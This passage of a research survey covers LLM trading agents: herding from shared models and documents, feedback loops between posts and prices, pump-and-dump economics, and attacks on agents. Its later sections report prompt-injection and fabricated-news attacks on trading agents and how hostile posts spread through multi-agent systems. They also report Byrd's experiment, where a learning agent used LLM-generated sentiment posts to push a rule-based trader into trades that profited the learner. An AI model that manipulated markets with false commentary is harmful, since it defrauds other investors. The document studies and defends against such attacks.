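The size of the effect depends heavily on the design. The experimenters wrote the commentary themselves, made it unanimous and repeated it every round, whereas real commentary usually contains some disagreement. They also told the agents how to respond to it, so the result partly reflects the agents following the prompt rather than believing a false claim. The experiment doesn't show whether agents would produce such a uniform story themselves. It used only three runs per condition, one asset and three models, all since overtaken by stronger ones. A stronger model might be more suspicious of the comments, though Sonnet, the strongest tested, did worst.

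### Same documents, same trades

Shared text can lead agents to act alike even when the text is true and nobody tells them how to use it. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song (2026) varied how many documents agents had in common. The agents looked up documents before each decision and traded cryptocurrency on historical minute-by-minute prices. They all saw the same market data and followed the same cautious risk limits. They could not communicate, and because the prices were historical, they could not affect one another through the market.

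The average correlation between the agents' actions rose from 0.04 when they had no documents in common to 0.41 when they had all of them in common. By the formula above, a hundred such agents act like about 20 independent traders in the first case and 2.4 in the second. Their combined positions also swung more widely when they shared documents, while the average agent's profits did not consistently improve. Song calls this herding, although no agent could observe another. The correlations are between actions rather than errors, so they may include cases where the agents were all right, such as when they all bought after reading a true report.

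In this experiment, sharing documents made the agents much more similar, while sharing only a price feed had little effect. The popular data services that brokers offer to customers' agents are therefore an important source of correlation, perhaps as important as the choice of model.

*Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 200 agents on four models at live prices for seven US trading days in October 2026. Each agent had a simulated account of $100,000. Each model had four groups of ten agents that could read one another's posts or notes and one group of ten that worked in isolation. All 50 agents on Anthropic's Opus 5.5, including the ten isolated ones, bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, 46 of them on the first day. Five of the isolated agents bought at the same price in the same second.

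Across the four models, two isolated agents from the same group placed a matching order on 11% of mornings, compared with 21% for agents that could read each other. If the isolated groups are a fair baseline, about half of the matching among communicating agents would have happened anyway. Someone who saw only the communicating groups would probably have called it herding. Fayaz and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should compare communicating agents with isolated ones and count only the extra similarity as influence.

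Agents with the same model didn't always make the same choice. Only five of the ten isolated DeepSeek agents bought TSMC, and only two of the ten isolated Grok agents did. The 200 accounts lost about $112,000 in total on semiconductor stocks, but seven days is too short to tell whether the agents made the same mistake or were just unlucky. The simulated orders couldn't move real prices, so the experiment doesn't show how so many purchases in the same second would have affected them.

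### Automated wealth management

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) models what could happen if many households let AI systems manage their savings. The simulation uses the actual returns of 20 large US stocks from 1990 to 2022. Its automated advisers are sets of rules, not language models. Kohli used Ross and colleagues' figure of 0.48 for the correlation between different companies' models.

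An adviser's view of a stock has a personal component, which reflects the client's circumstances and makes up 40% of the variance. The remaining 60% comes from the model. Of this, 48% is common to every company's models and 52% is specific to one company. The correlation between two clients' views is therefore:

ρ = 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52H)

H is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same company's model, which equals the sum of the squared market shares. One company had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which gives an H of 0.66 and a ρ of 0.49. The clients are then equivalent to at most 2.0 independent investors, however many there are. Businesses spread their spending on models more evenly, which gives an H of 0.28 and a limit of 2.7. Even if every client used a different company's model, the limit would be only 3.5, because all models share so much of the view.

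In Kohli's simulation, a more concentrated market for models did not lead to worse sell-offs. Sell-offs were measured by the five-day fall in the whole market that the advisers themselves caused, at a level exceeded only 1% of the time. This fall was 0.62% when advisers managed 1% of the market and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Advisers usually sell one stock to buy another, so shared views mostly move money between stocks.

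The market-wide selling came from automatic risk rules. Half of the advisers cut their clients' holdings when volatility rose above a target, and 30% halved holdings after a 15% loss. Many clients therefore sold on the same day. Kohli compared these advisers with older automated services that held identical views but reviewed clients once a month, on different days. The newer advisers caused market-wide falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large. In a replay of the 2020 crash, advisers with 10% of the market deepened the fall by more than 8 percentage points. They didn't deepen the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, when they sold early and bought back before the bottom.

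Concentration matters much more if one company's models go wrong. Kohli gave the advisers that used one company's models a falsely pessimistic view for five days. The market fell 1.05% when that company served 80% of clients and 0.19% when it served 10%. When every company's models received the false view, the market fell about 1.2% regardless of their market shares. Similarly, the same false commentary misled all of Ross and colleagues' models. Shared views do cause market-wide selling if the shared view is that everything is overpriced, which limits the claim that they don't.

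Kohli also argues that concentration causes crowding into individual stocks, but the simulation supports this only weakly. Replacing one dominant company with ten equal ones reduced distortions between stocks by about 5% when advisers held strong views and had no measurable effect when they didn't.

### Which remedies work

One might want to reduce how similar agents' views are or how much they sell together. Begin and colleagues tested ways to make views less alike. Mixing two models lowered the correlation between errors to 0.40. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced it from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. Varying how random the copies' answers were had a similar effect on the correlation but lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) reports that the gains come from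 models whose errors differ, and that adding more top models is not enough because the strongest ones make such similar forecasts.

Kohli tested remedies against market-wide selling, with advisers managing 5% of the market.

| Remedy | Change in the advisers' extreme market-wide selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model companies in place of one dominant one | No measurable change |
| Doubling the personal component of views, from 40% to 80% | +6% |
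| Adding random noise to each adviser's views | Between 0% and +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Giving clients different settings for their risk rules | −52% |
| Capping the advisers' total trading once it becomes heavy | −27% to −59%, depending on the cap |
| Five-day trades, different settings and a moderate cap together | −63% |

The remedies that worked changed when and how fast advisers sold, but left their views as correlated as before. Adding noise to those views made things worse because advisers kept trading on the noise. At the highest level tested, they replaced their portfolios about 11 times a year instead of once, and their clients paid for the extra trades. Giving advisers different settings helped most with rules triggered by volatility, which every adviser measures the same way. Slower trading helped most with rules triggered by losses, because a gradual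 sale pushes fewer other clients past their own limits. The combined remedy also roughly halved the market fall caused by a false view that reached every company's models.

These percentages come from one simulation of a simplified market, with no investors who spot the advisers' selling and either buy the bargains or sell ahead of them. But the combined remedy reduced selling by 59–70% under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions Kohli tried. Agents built on real language models may also respond to the same input in ways that fixed rules don't capture. The three models in Wang and Saxena's crash simulation, for instance, usually sold in response to the same false headline but reacted differently when only the price fell.

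Ross and colleagues also point out that each owner wants the most capable model available, even if a wider mix would be better for the market. An owner who picks a weaker model for variety loses money, while everyone else benefits. Varying the settings of risk rules avoids most of this conflict, since each client keeps a limit on losses and Kohli found no measurable cost to clients. But a single client can't vary a whole population's settings, so brokers or regulators would have to make the decision.

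## How posts and prices reinforce each other

Suppose a company's share price rises by $1 after a good sales report. Agents that own the share post explanations of the rise, such as strong demand for the company's products. Other agents read these posts, take them as fresh evidence that the company is doing well, and buy. Their purchases raise the price again, which prompts more posts explaining the new rise. This feedback loop can also run downwards, when a falling price leads to gloomy posts and more selling.

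The report may fully justify the first $1 rise. The later rises are dangerous if they are based only on agents' explanations of the earlier ones.

### How far a small rise can go

Suppose each move causes a further move g times as large. A first move of Δ then leads to a total of:

Δ + gΔ + g²Δ + … = Δ / (1 − g)

If g is 0.5, the first $1 move causes another of 50 cents, then one of 25 cents, and so on, for a total of $2. If g is 0.9, the total is $10. The stronger loop also takes longer to finish. The price covers 90% of the total distance within four moves when g is 0.5, but needs 22 when g is 0.9.

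When g = 1, every $1 rise causes another $1 rise, so the sum has no limit. When g is above 1, each rise is larger than the last. No real market can continue like this for long, because buyers run out of cash and owners start to sell, which lowers g.

The total is very sensitive to g when g is close to 1. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total from $2 to $2.22, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from $10 to $20. The same small increase in how strongly agents respond to posts could therefore have a much larger effect in one market than in another.

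The value of g depends on how much commentary a price move produces, how many shares readers trade because of it, and the price impact of those trades. In the earlier example, the price impact was one cent per thousand shares. If a $1 rise leads readers of posts to buy 70,000 shares, and leads traders who think the price is now too high to sell 20,000, the net purchase of 50,000 shares adds 50 cents, so g is 0.5. If the second group sells 100,000 shares instead, g is −0.3 and the price ends up only about 77 cents higher, even though the posts still led readers to buy.

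### One report, many posts

Readers of posts can easily count the same evidence several times. Suppose a sales report is right 70% of the time, like the private signals in the cascade example, and five agents each post an opinion based on it. A reader who knows that the posts share a source should be 70% confident, but one who treats them as five independent reports will be 98.6% confident.

Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel modeled this mistake in *Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Unidimensional Opinions* (2003). Each person starts with a private estimate of some unknown quantity, then listens to the same group of people in every round. Everyone averages the opinions they hear as if each contained only new, independent information. This assumption is correct in the first round, but from the second round on, the opinions contain some of the same information because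 the speakers have already listened to one another.

For example, suppose five equally reliable agents estimate a share's value. Agent A estimates $60 and the other four estimate $50 each, so the best combined estimate is $52. A reads the other four agents' posts, but they read only A's. After one round, A has averaged all five estimates and posts $52, while each of the others has averaged $60 and $50 and posts $55. In the next round, A averages its own $52 with the four $55s and gets $54.40. A's estimate rises because the $55s already include its original $60, which A now counts again as if it were independent support for a higher value.

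The group eventually settles at about $53.85. A's estimate has a weight of 5/13, or 38%, in this consensus, although its reliability justifies only 20%. In the model, an agent's influence depends on how many other agents read it and how influential those readers are, so a widely read agent can pull the whole group towards its own error without trying to mislead anyone.

A language model could avoid some double counting if posts named their sources and its software kept track of them, though paraphrased posts are harder to trace to a common origin. Prices can also cause double counting, because a post may cite the latest rise as proof that the company is doing well, even though the rise came from people who bought after reading the previous post.

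### Simulated markets with forums

*TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates the whole loop in a model of the Chinese stock market. In the main runs, 100 agents based on GPT-4o traded for five months, starting from real market data for June 2023. The agents' personas, based on the trading records of 639 real investors, included habits such as selling winners too early and favouring long shots. Every day, each agent read news and posts, described its beliefs about the market, traded, and wrote a post of its own.

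The forum showed each agent posts by agents that traded similarly, and ranked the posts by votes and age. Agents therefore mostly read posts by those with similar positions, and popular opinions reached more readers. Both features make double counting more likely.

Agents' optimism and the price index rose and fell together. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which optimism leads to buying and the higher price justifies the optimism. But the same pattern would appear if rising prices made agents optimistic and their posts had no effect. A two-month comparison gives better evidence that posts matter. With the forum switched off, the correlation between simulated and real prices fell from 0.77 to −0.50. Posts evidently changed the course of prices, but the comparison can't show whether they amplified price moves, because it measures only how closely the simulation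 matched the real market.

In the rumour experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the real headlines shown to the best-connected agents with exaggerated bad news, such as a claim that a large shipping company was on the verge of bankruptcy. The ratio of sales to purchases rose from 0.495 to 0.997, agents valued assets 27.5% lower on average, and prices fell sharply while prices in the comparison market stayed stable.

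An agent that believes a company is about to go bankrupt has good reason to sell, so the rumours alone may have caused much of this fall, without any feedback between posts and prices. Running the same rumours without the forum would have separated the two effects. Other runs used 1,000 agents, but these covered one month and tested how well prices matched the real market, so they don't show whether a larger crowd reacts more strongly to rumours.

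*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) used a smaller market with a realistic order book. Eight GPT-4o agents traded a share that paid an average dividend of $1.40 per round, while cash earned 5% interest. The fundamental value was therefore $1.40 / 0.05, or $28. Two agents had no particular strategy, two were optimists, two were speculators and two were market makers.

When trading started at $14, the price rose towards $28. When it started at $56, the price stayed far too high for all 15 rounds. Lopez-Lira counts this as a bubble, but the experimenter set the high starting price and the agents failed to correct it. The agents also had no forum. The result may not be very stable, since a sample prompt in the same paper shows a market that opened at $56 and traded at $28 one round later.

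In November 2025 Lopez-Lira presented a version in which agents could send messages. It had two influencers who tried to move the price, four followers prone to social influence, two value investors and a contrarian. The share started at its fundamental value of $28. The influencers called it undervalued, the followers repeated this and bought, and by round 2 the price was $30.80, 10% above that value. The contrarian's warning made no difference. The influencers then called the share overvalued, the followers changed their minds, and the price fell back.

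The next section covers this kind of deliberate promotion, but the followers' part in it is also relevant to the loop. One follower's private reasoning included the goal of encouraging more buying to drive the price higher. That follower was both relying on the commentary and adding to it for its own benefit. The value investors' selling at the peak was the opposing force that lowers g. The test lasted only five rounds. It also had no matching run in which agents couldn't send messages, so we can't tell how much of the $2.80 rise came from the posts.

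### Hostile posts inside a layered system

A single trading system may contain several agents that read one another's reports, which could spread a false claim or dilute it. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) followed hostile posts through such systems. In the basic layered design, one analyst reads social media, another reads news and a third reads company accounts. A coordinator combines their reports, and a risk controller checks the resulting trade.

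An attacker supplied 15% to 75% of the posts the system read, all of them negative about Apple. Sua and colleagues compared forecasts with and without the attack and averaged the difference. The table shows how much more negative the final view became, on the agents' own forecast scale.

| Design | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent reads everything | 1.15–1.49 | 1.46–1.90 |
| Three analysts, one coordinator | 0.41–0.64 | 0.55–0.87 |
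| Three analysts, two coordinators whose views are merged | 0.28–0.50 | 0.63–0.94 |
| Three analysts, three coordinators that each compare two sources | 0.31–0.41 | 0.25–0.34 |

The single agent saw the same news and accounts as the analysts, but its view moved much further. Forming a separate opinion from each source before combining them seems to have limited the shift. A second coordinator helped with GPT-4o-mini but not with Qwen, so extra layers don't reliably help on their own. The design in the last row did well with both models, probably because one of its three coordinators saw only the news and accounts reports, and that coordinator's view barely changed.

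With GPT-4o-mini, the attack reduced the single agent's return over the month by 5.2 to 6.2 percentage points, compared with 0.3 to 2.4 points for the system with two coordinators. Posts that were randomly positive or negative did little harm. These results come from one stock in one month of 2021, with historical prices that the agents' trades couldn't move.

The damping could still matter a great deal in a real loop. If agents' trades are proportional to the shift in their views, a design that cuts the shift to a third would lower a g of 0.9 to 0.3. The total effect of a $1 move would then be $1.43 instead of $10. But this protection would be much weaker if the news analyst's sources repeated the same claim, and it would disappear if every input carried it, as with the identical false commentary that Ross and colleagues gave to all their agents.

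### Prices that stayed near fundamental value

People reliably produce bubbles in a well-known laboratory market, even when they have all the information they need to value the asset. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) runs this market with language models as the traders. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. Each period, a share pays 0.4 or 1 unit with equal probability, and cash earns 5%. After 30 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. The fundamental value is therefore 14 throughout.

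Each single-model market had 20 copies of one model, all instructed to maximise profit. The mixed markets had four copies of each of the six models. For comparison, Henning and colleagues ran 19 markets with human traders. The gaps below are the square roots of the average squared differences they report.

| Traders | Typical gap from 14 | What the price did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Stayed close to 14 |
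| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Stayed close to 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Fell well below 14, then recovered |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a fall below 14 |
| All six models together | 2.4 | Close to 14 in two runs, a bubble in the third |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Kept rising, with no crash |
| People | 20.7 | Large bubble |

Even the worst model's gap was a quarter of the human gap. Ross and colleagues similarly found that prices tracked fundamental value more closely as agents replaced noise traders.

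However, the traders saw earlier prices and kept private notes but couldn't read one another's posts, so the experiment tests only whether rising prices attract buyers directly. Measured this way, g was low for the better models.

In *Too Smart to be Human* (Garcia, 2026), AI agents bought 45% less often after a share went viral, whereas human investors tend to buy shares that suddenly attract a lot of attention. *Online Appendix 1*, which evidently documents the same experiment, describes 96 agents trading Apple, Nvidia and two meme stocks, AMC and GameStop, for 252 simulated days. The treatment raised mentions of the meme stocks from a few hundred to at least 45,000 and put them first in a ranking of popular shares. Two-thirds of the agents saw this change, starting on day 60 or 120.

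Buying fell for five of the six personas. The effect was close to zero for the sixth, which followed the crowd and feared missing out. Garcia attributes the overall result mainly to scepticism that models learn from investment advice warning against chasing popular shares. If that is right, viral posts could make g negative among such agents, because attention would reduce demand just as the price was rising.

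Higher transaction costs may also have contributed to the drop, since the crowd-following agents cited a jump in these costs in 61.1% of their explanations for not trading. The persona prompts may have mattered too, because one told the agent to avoid viral shares and another ruled out AMC and GameStop. Prices followed a random path that the agents' trades didn't affect, and the agents couldn't communicate, so the experiment tests only the step from attention to buying and not the rest of the loop.

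### Why the experiments disagree

The simulations differ in which parts of the loop they contain and in what the designers asked the agents to do.

| Experiment | Agents read one another's posts | Trades move the price | Instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Personas with real investors' biases | Optimism and prices rose and fell together |
| Lopez-Lira, no messages | No | Yes | Mixed strategies, including optimists | A price set too high stayed high |
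| Lopez-Lira, with messages | Yes | Yes | Influencers, followers and sceptics | A 10% bubble that burst |
| Henning and colleagues | No | Yes | Maximise profit | Mostly close to fundamental value |
| Garcia | No | No | Six personas | Attention reduced buying |

Only two of these experiments contain the whole loop, and in both the designers built some of the crowd-following into the agents. Yang and colleagues, for example, asked every agent to describe the mood of the market each time it updated its beliefs. The two experiments show that a loop can form among agents disposed to join one. The calmer results come from markets missing at least one part of the loop, so they can't show that a complete loop would fail to form.

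Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran a version of Henning and colleagues' market with 14 models and changed the prompts. Bubbles were significantly smaller when prompts suppressed particular biases and larger when prompts amplified them. Because only the instructions changed, this is stronger evidence that instructions affect bubbles than a comparison between separate studies. It also fits with Lopez-Lira's observation that agents follow their assigned strategy even when it loses money.

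The typical gap also varied by model, from 0.7 to 5.1, even though Henning and colleagues gave every model the same instructions. The two best results came from relatively capable models of the time, but six models are too few to establish a trend, and newer ones may behave differently.

Personas are a less dependable explanation. Garcia's crowd-followers were instructed to fear missing out and still didn't buy more, while Lopez-Lira's followers did. But Lopez-Lira's agents received arguments for buying, whereas Garcia's saw popularity figures. Another difference is that transaction costs gave Garcia's agents a reason to hold back.

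The rules for ending the market probably also explain part of the disagreement. Henning and colleagues guaranteed to buy back every share at 14, so anyone who paid 20 could foresee the loss. Lopez-Lira's market in which the $56 starting price persisted had no buyback, and valued agents' shares at the last market price when trading ended. An agent with many shares therefore had less reason to bring down a price that raised the value of its holdings. Like Lopez-Lira's shares, real shares come with no guarantee that anyone will buy them back at fundamental value.

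The experiments also conflict on the disposition effect, the habit of selling winners too early and keeping losers too long. Ouyang and Sui found a strong disposition effect, while Garcia found that agents cut their losses, so it is unsafe to generalize about whether language models share a given human bias. Ouyang and Sui also found that agents' trades follow their stated forecasts much more closely than people's do. A post that changes an agent's forecast is therefore more likely to lead to an order than one that changes a person's, which would raise g even if agents are harder to persuade.

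### What happens on real forums

People use language models to write posts about shares, and the effects seem to depend on the forum. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Finance in the Age of AI*, studied machine-written content on two sites from 2022 to 2024. On Seeking Alpha, which selects the articles it publishes, contributors used AI to cope with scarce information, and the content helped prices reflect what was known about companies. On WallStreetBets, an unmoderated Reddit forum, users turned to AI when small investors were already buying heavily, and their posts led to more discussion and more noise trading.

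On WallStreetBets, buying was followed by posts and then more trading, which is what a feedback loop would produce. An outside event, such as a surprising announcement, could also have caused both the posts and the trading. People wrote the content with AI as a tool, and most readers were presumably people too, so the study can't show how trading agents would respond. It does suggest that a forum's rules affect g, because selection can remove posts that merely repeat a price rise before anyone mistakes them for news.

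## Pump-and-dump schemes and false commentary

A feedback loop between posts and prices can form even if nobody wants one. In a pump-and-dump, someone who already owns the asset starts the loop on purpose so they can sell at the higher price. A trading agent could be the promoter or one of the buyers.

### Where the profit comes from

Suppose a share costs 50 cents, and every thousand shares bought or sold moves the price by one cent. An organiser buys 10,000 shares, which raises the price to 60 cents, and pays 55 cents per share on average. If the organiser sells them all before anyone else trades, the price falls back to 50 cents and the average sale price is also 55 cents, so the organiser makes nothing and still has to pay fees.

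Now suppose the organiser promotes the share and followers buy 40,000 shares, which raises the price to $1. The organiser sells at 95 cents on average and makes $4,000. The followers paid 80 cents on average. When they sell, the price falls from 90 cents to 50, so they receive 70 cents on average and lose $4,000 between them. If the organiser buys N shares and the followers buy F, the general result is:

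organiser's profit = followers' loss = λNF

The profit grows with the price impact λ, which is large in thinly traded assets because few people are waiting to trade. A low price also reduces the money the organiser needs upfront. The same trades in a $50 share would still make $4,000, but the organiser would have to put up about $500,000 instead of $5,500. *To the moon* (Kamps and Kleinberg, 2018) lists low price, low trading volume, a small total market value and a lack of reliable information among the features of typical targets. Without reliable information, buyers can't easily check a promoter's claims.

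Some followers make money. The first buys at just over 60 cents and could sell at almost $1, while the last pays the full $1. Someone who knows a pump is under way may therefore join, hoping to sell to a slower buyer.

### The record of crypto schemes

The best measurements of pump-and-dumps come from cryptocurrencies, digital coins that trade on hundreds of loosely regulated exchanges. Organisers in the US stock market hide because the schemes are illegal there, but many crypto organisers have announced their pumps in advance on messaging apps such as Telegram and Discord. Kamps and Kleinberg report that a traditional scheme takes days to weeks, while a crypto scheme takes minutes to hours.

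Xu and Livshits (2019), in *The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme*, traced 412 pumps between June 2018 and February 2019. Organisers told members the time and exchange beforehand but kept the coin's name secret until the last moment. They usually published the name as a picture that software would struggle to read. Current language models read such pictures easily, so this precaution would no longer stop programs from getting the name.

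On 14 November 2018, at least four Telegram channels promoted BVB, a dormant coin named after a German football club. The price more than tripled in 18 seconds. The slowest channel published the name 19 seconds after the fastest, when the price had peaked, so people who relied on that channel could not profit. Three and a half minutes after the pump began, the price was lower than before it.

Xu and Livshits estimate that organisers made $1.1 million from the 348 pumps with price data, a return of 18%, assuming they bought just before each pump and sold everything on the way up. Their return was 57% on Cryptopia, a small, thinly traded exchange with many obscure coins, and 15% on Binance, a very large one. However, Binance accounted for about three-quarters of the total profit because organisers had more followers to sell to there.

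Other counts are much higher. *The Economics of Cryptocurrency Pump and Dump Schemes* found 3,767 pump signals on Telegram and 1,051 on Discord in six months of 2018. Xu and Livshits included only pumps with a countdown and counted near-simultaneous announcements of the same coin as one event.

Li, Shin and Wang examined 500 pumps on three exchanges in *Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Schemes* (2025). Prices rose by more than 25% on average, then lost most of that gain within an hour. They had already risen by about 5% in the minutes before the organisers announced the coin's name, probably because the organisers were buying. Some organisers also sold premium memberships that gave early access to the name. These insiders made about $10,000 from an average pump. Other buyers made money on average only if they bought in the first 20 or 30 seconds and sold quickly.

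Li and colleagues also studied 1,496 pumps on PancakeSwap, an exchange whose public records link trades to individual accounts. People who had done well in earlier pumps were more likely to join another, and they lost more when they did. They seem to have mistaken luck for skill. A trading agent that keeps notes on its past trades could conceivably make the same mistake after one lucky pump.

Pump-and-dump schemes don't always depend on lies. Li and colleagues point out that crypto pumps typically involve no false news, and that members probably know this, but Kamps and Kleinberg list misinformation as the usual tactic. Both accounts can be true, because organisers also asked members to promote the coin to outsiders, who may have heard only the praise.

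The harm may extend beyond the people who take part. In November 2017 the exchange Bittrex banned pumps. The prices of its coins then rose by 6–15% relative to coins elsewhere, and trading volume rose by 23–36%. In October 2018 the exchange Yobit announced that it would run pumps itself, and its coins' relative prices fell by 12–16% and their volume by 34–44%. Li and colleagues infer that pumps deter ordinary investors, though two exchanges are a small sample. Kluger and Saglam (2025), in *Pump and Dump*, found in experimental markets that manipulation made prices less efficient even when the manipulator failed.

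### A program that learned to post for profit

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) tested whether a learning algorithm that controlled a language model would learn to use false commentary without being told to. The algorithm traded one asset at a time on a simulated exchange that replayed every order from five real days of trading in eight US companies and one fund.

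About every 30 seconds, the learner chose two numbers, how many shares to buy or sell and a score between −1 and 1. The software turned the score into a phrase such as "extremely negative", and Llama 3.2, a small language model, wrote a post in that tone. The learner's only goal was to increase the value of its portfolio, and it had no information about what either number did.

The other trader, the reader, acted about once a minute. It took a random sample of recent posts, used a separate program to label each one positive, neutral or negative, and traded in the direction of the strongest label. Most of the posts came from a language model that had commented on the historical orders. Byrd ran the market 180 times with the learner's posts and 180 times without them.

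| Average result per one-hour session | Learner doesn't post | Learner posts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's profit | $533 | $803 | +50% |
| Reader's loss | $17 | $20 | +14% |

Byrd concludes that the learner used its posts to push the reader into trades that helped the learner. The learner's average profit rose for seven of the nine assets, and its median profit rose for eight.

The dollar amounts make this conclusion less certain. The learner gained an extra $270, while the reader lost only about $2.50 more, so almost none of the extra profit can have come directly from the reader. If the posts worked, they made the reader move the price, and the learner then profited at the expense of the replayed orders, which couldn't react. The learner also added only about two posts a minute to a feed that gained a hundred or more, so the reader rarely saw them if it sampled the feed evenly.

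Chance could explain part of the gain. Results for most of the assets varied by thousands of dollars from run to run. If the runs were independent, the $270 gain would be only about 1.4 times its standard error, and researchers usually look for at least 2. Both sets of runs used the same days, so a paired comparison might give a clearer answer, but Byrd reports no significance test. The paper also doesn't compare the tone of the posts with the learner's trades, so it doesn't establish that the learner bought the share, praised it and then sold it.

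The test was also easy for the learner, which traded in the same hour it had already practised on five times. When it traded alone in a later half-hour it hadn't seen, it made only about $20 on average. The reader was also easy to fool, because it used a fixed rule and could never learn to distrust the feed. Byrd suggests replacing the reader with a trader that learns, to find out how much manipulation it takes before that trader ignores the posts.

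Even so, the design is a realistic example of how false promotion could arise without anyone intending it. The learner chose a tone because it had worked before. The language model, asked for an opinionated post, supplied the claims and sometimes invented them, as when it described a sale of 10,000 shares that never happened. Byrd called a later version of this work *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (2025). This kind of behaviour doesn't require language either. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that learning algorithms in simulated markets find ways to manipulate prices for profit.

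### When the agent believes the news

Byrd's reader only measured the tone of posts. Wang and Saxena tested agents that read the text and reason about it. The attacker in their tests can post in public but can't see or change the agents' software.

Wang and Saxena compared two kinds of hostile text across 15 US stocks. Prompt injection, which is text meant to give the agent new orders, changed 14% of decisions. Fabricated news or market information changed 62%. In 150 repeat runs without hostile text, the agent never changed its decision, so random variation doesn't explain the difference.

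The agent mostly resisted new orders because they conflicted with the trading instructions it already had. False news doesn't conflict with those instructions, because they require the agent to treat news as evidence. An agent can therefore follow its owner's rules and still make the trade an attacker wants.

The 62% includes any change in the action or the number of shares, even a switch from buying to doing nothing, so it isn't the share of trades an attacker could dictate. But in a related test with invented events, 87% of the changed decisions went in the direction the attacker intended.

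A deceived agent doesn't necessarily lose money. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of prices for six stocks and repeatedly gave the agent false good news. Starting with $10,000, it ended up $1,309 better off on average because it held more shares while these stocks mostly rose. One stock produced most of that gain. The agent also took much more risk, and the largest fall in its account's value deepened by an average of 7.9 percentage points. Repeated false bad news cost it $309 on average.

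The attacker in these tests makes no money from posting alone. To complete a pump-and-dump, the attacker would also need to own the share beforehand and sell it to the deceived agents.

### Which defences worked

Larger models helped only partly. On five of the strongest attacks, false information changed 65% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions and 44% of those of the larger GPT-4o. GPT-4o could detect false claims that contradicted the market data in its prompt. Invented events often contradict nothing in the prompt, and they still changed 93% of its decisions. They changed only 43% of the decisions of GPT-5, a later model that reasons at length before answering, but GPT-5 did worse on some other attacks, and false information changed 45% of its decisions overall. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which may do better, but even a perfect reasoner can't confirm an event from a single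 report.

Results also depend on how a test presents the false item. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored the item every time when the researchers marked it as suspicious, but the same item changed 46% of the model's decisions when it appeared as an ordinary headline. A safety test that marks false items as suspicious can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

Wang and Saxena then divided the work among several agents, all based on the same small model. They scored each arrangement twice, first against the single agent's normal decision and then against the arrangement's own decision without false information.

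| Arrangement | Changed, against the single agent's normal decision | Changed, against its own normal decision |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75% | 75% |
| A news analyst, then a risk reviewer, then a trader | 28% | 31% |
| Three analysts, a coordinator who combines their reports, then a trader | 9% | 10% |
| Three analysts who debate, then a trader | 74% | 84% |

Debate failed because the analysts started from the same false report and counted one another's agreement as further support. The same double counting lets a single opinion spread through a group of posters. The coordinator compared the claim with the other analysts' assessments and the market data, then passed on a cautious summary. The false claim still appeared in at least one agent's report in every run, so the protection came from the trader's decision not to act on it. Sua and colleagues' layered systems also reduced the effect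 of hostile posts.

A cautious trader may also ignore true news. Wang and Saxena found that, without false information, the coordinator design made the same decisions as the single agent on all eight stocks, but only one decision was a trade. They didn't test how it responded to a genuine report of a dramatic event, which matters because a design that rejects nine out of ten false reports is much less useful if it also rejects most true ones.

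Simpler measures had mixed results. Telling the agent to trade conservatively instead of aggressively reduced the share of changed decisions from 70% to 28%, but the agent was still vulnerable on two of the five stocks tested. Surrounding a false report with up to 240 ordinary headlines made no difference to the strongest attacks. Wang and Saxena also propose checking claims against independent sources and limiting how much one unverified report can change a portfolio, but they haven't measured how well either works.

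Such limits protect an owner more than they protect the market. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* that agents can each stay within their own limits while their combined trades cause harm.

An agent could instead ignore all machine-written commentary, but it would lose useful information. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that the tone of AI-written articles on Seeking Alpha predicted later returns, and it linked these articles to narrower spreads. Because Seeking Alpha selects what it publishes, checking a text's source is probably more useful than checking whether a machine wrote it.

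### Tokens sold on the promise of AI

Since late 2024, many crypto projects have sold tokens tied to AI agents that supposedly trade or give investment advice. A token holder is betting on the project's popularity at least as much as on the agent's trading. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) surveys more than 1,900 crypto projects labelled as AI and examines ten closely. All three researchers are affiliated with crypto companies, either Pantera Capital or Ava Labs.

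Only three of the ten projects actively traded with pooled money. Even where a project's transactions were public, the researchers couldn't verify that a program had made the trades, because the public record doesn't show whether a person approved them. Developers of Eliza, the largest of these projects, told the researchers that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.

Yu and colleagues then calculated the gains and losses of 925,323 accounts that had held tokens from 11 projects. By the end of February 2026, the holders had lost a combined $191.7 million, while the projects' own funds had gained $34.3 million. The tokens had fallen by an average of 93% from their peaks, and about 62% of accounts had lost money. The top 1% of profitable accounts made 81% of all gains, or $1.81 billion.

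These figures imply that the winners gained about $2.2 billion and the losers lost about $2.4 billion. The net loss is therefore small compared with the amount that moved from losers to winners. Most holders lost very little, and the median loss at Eliza was $3.93.

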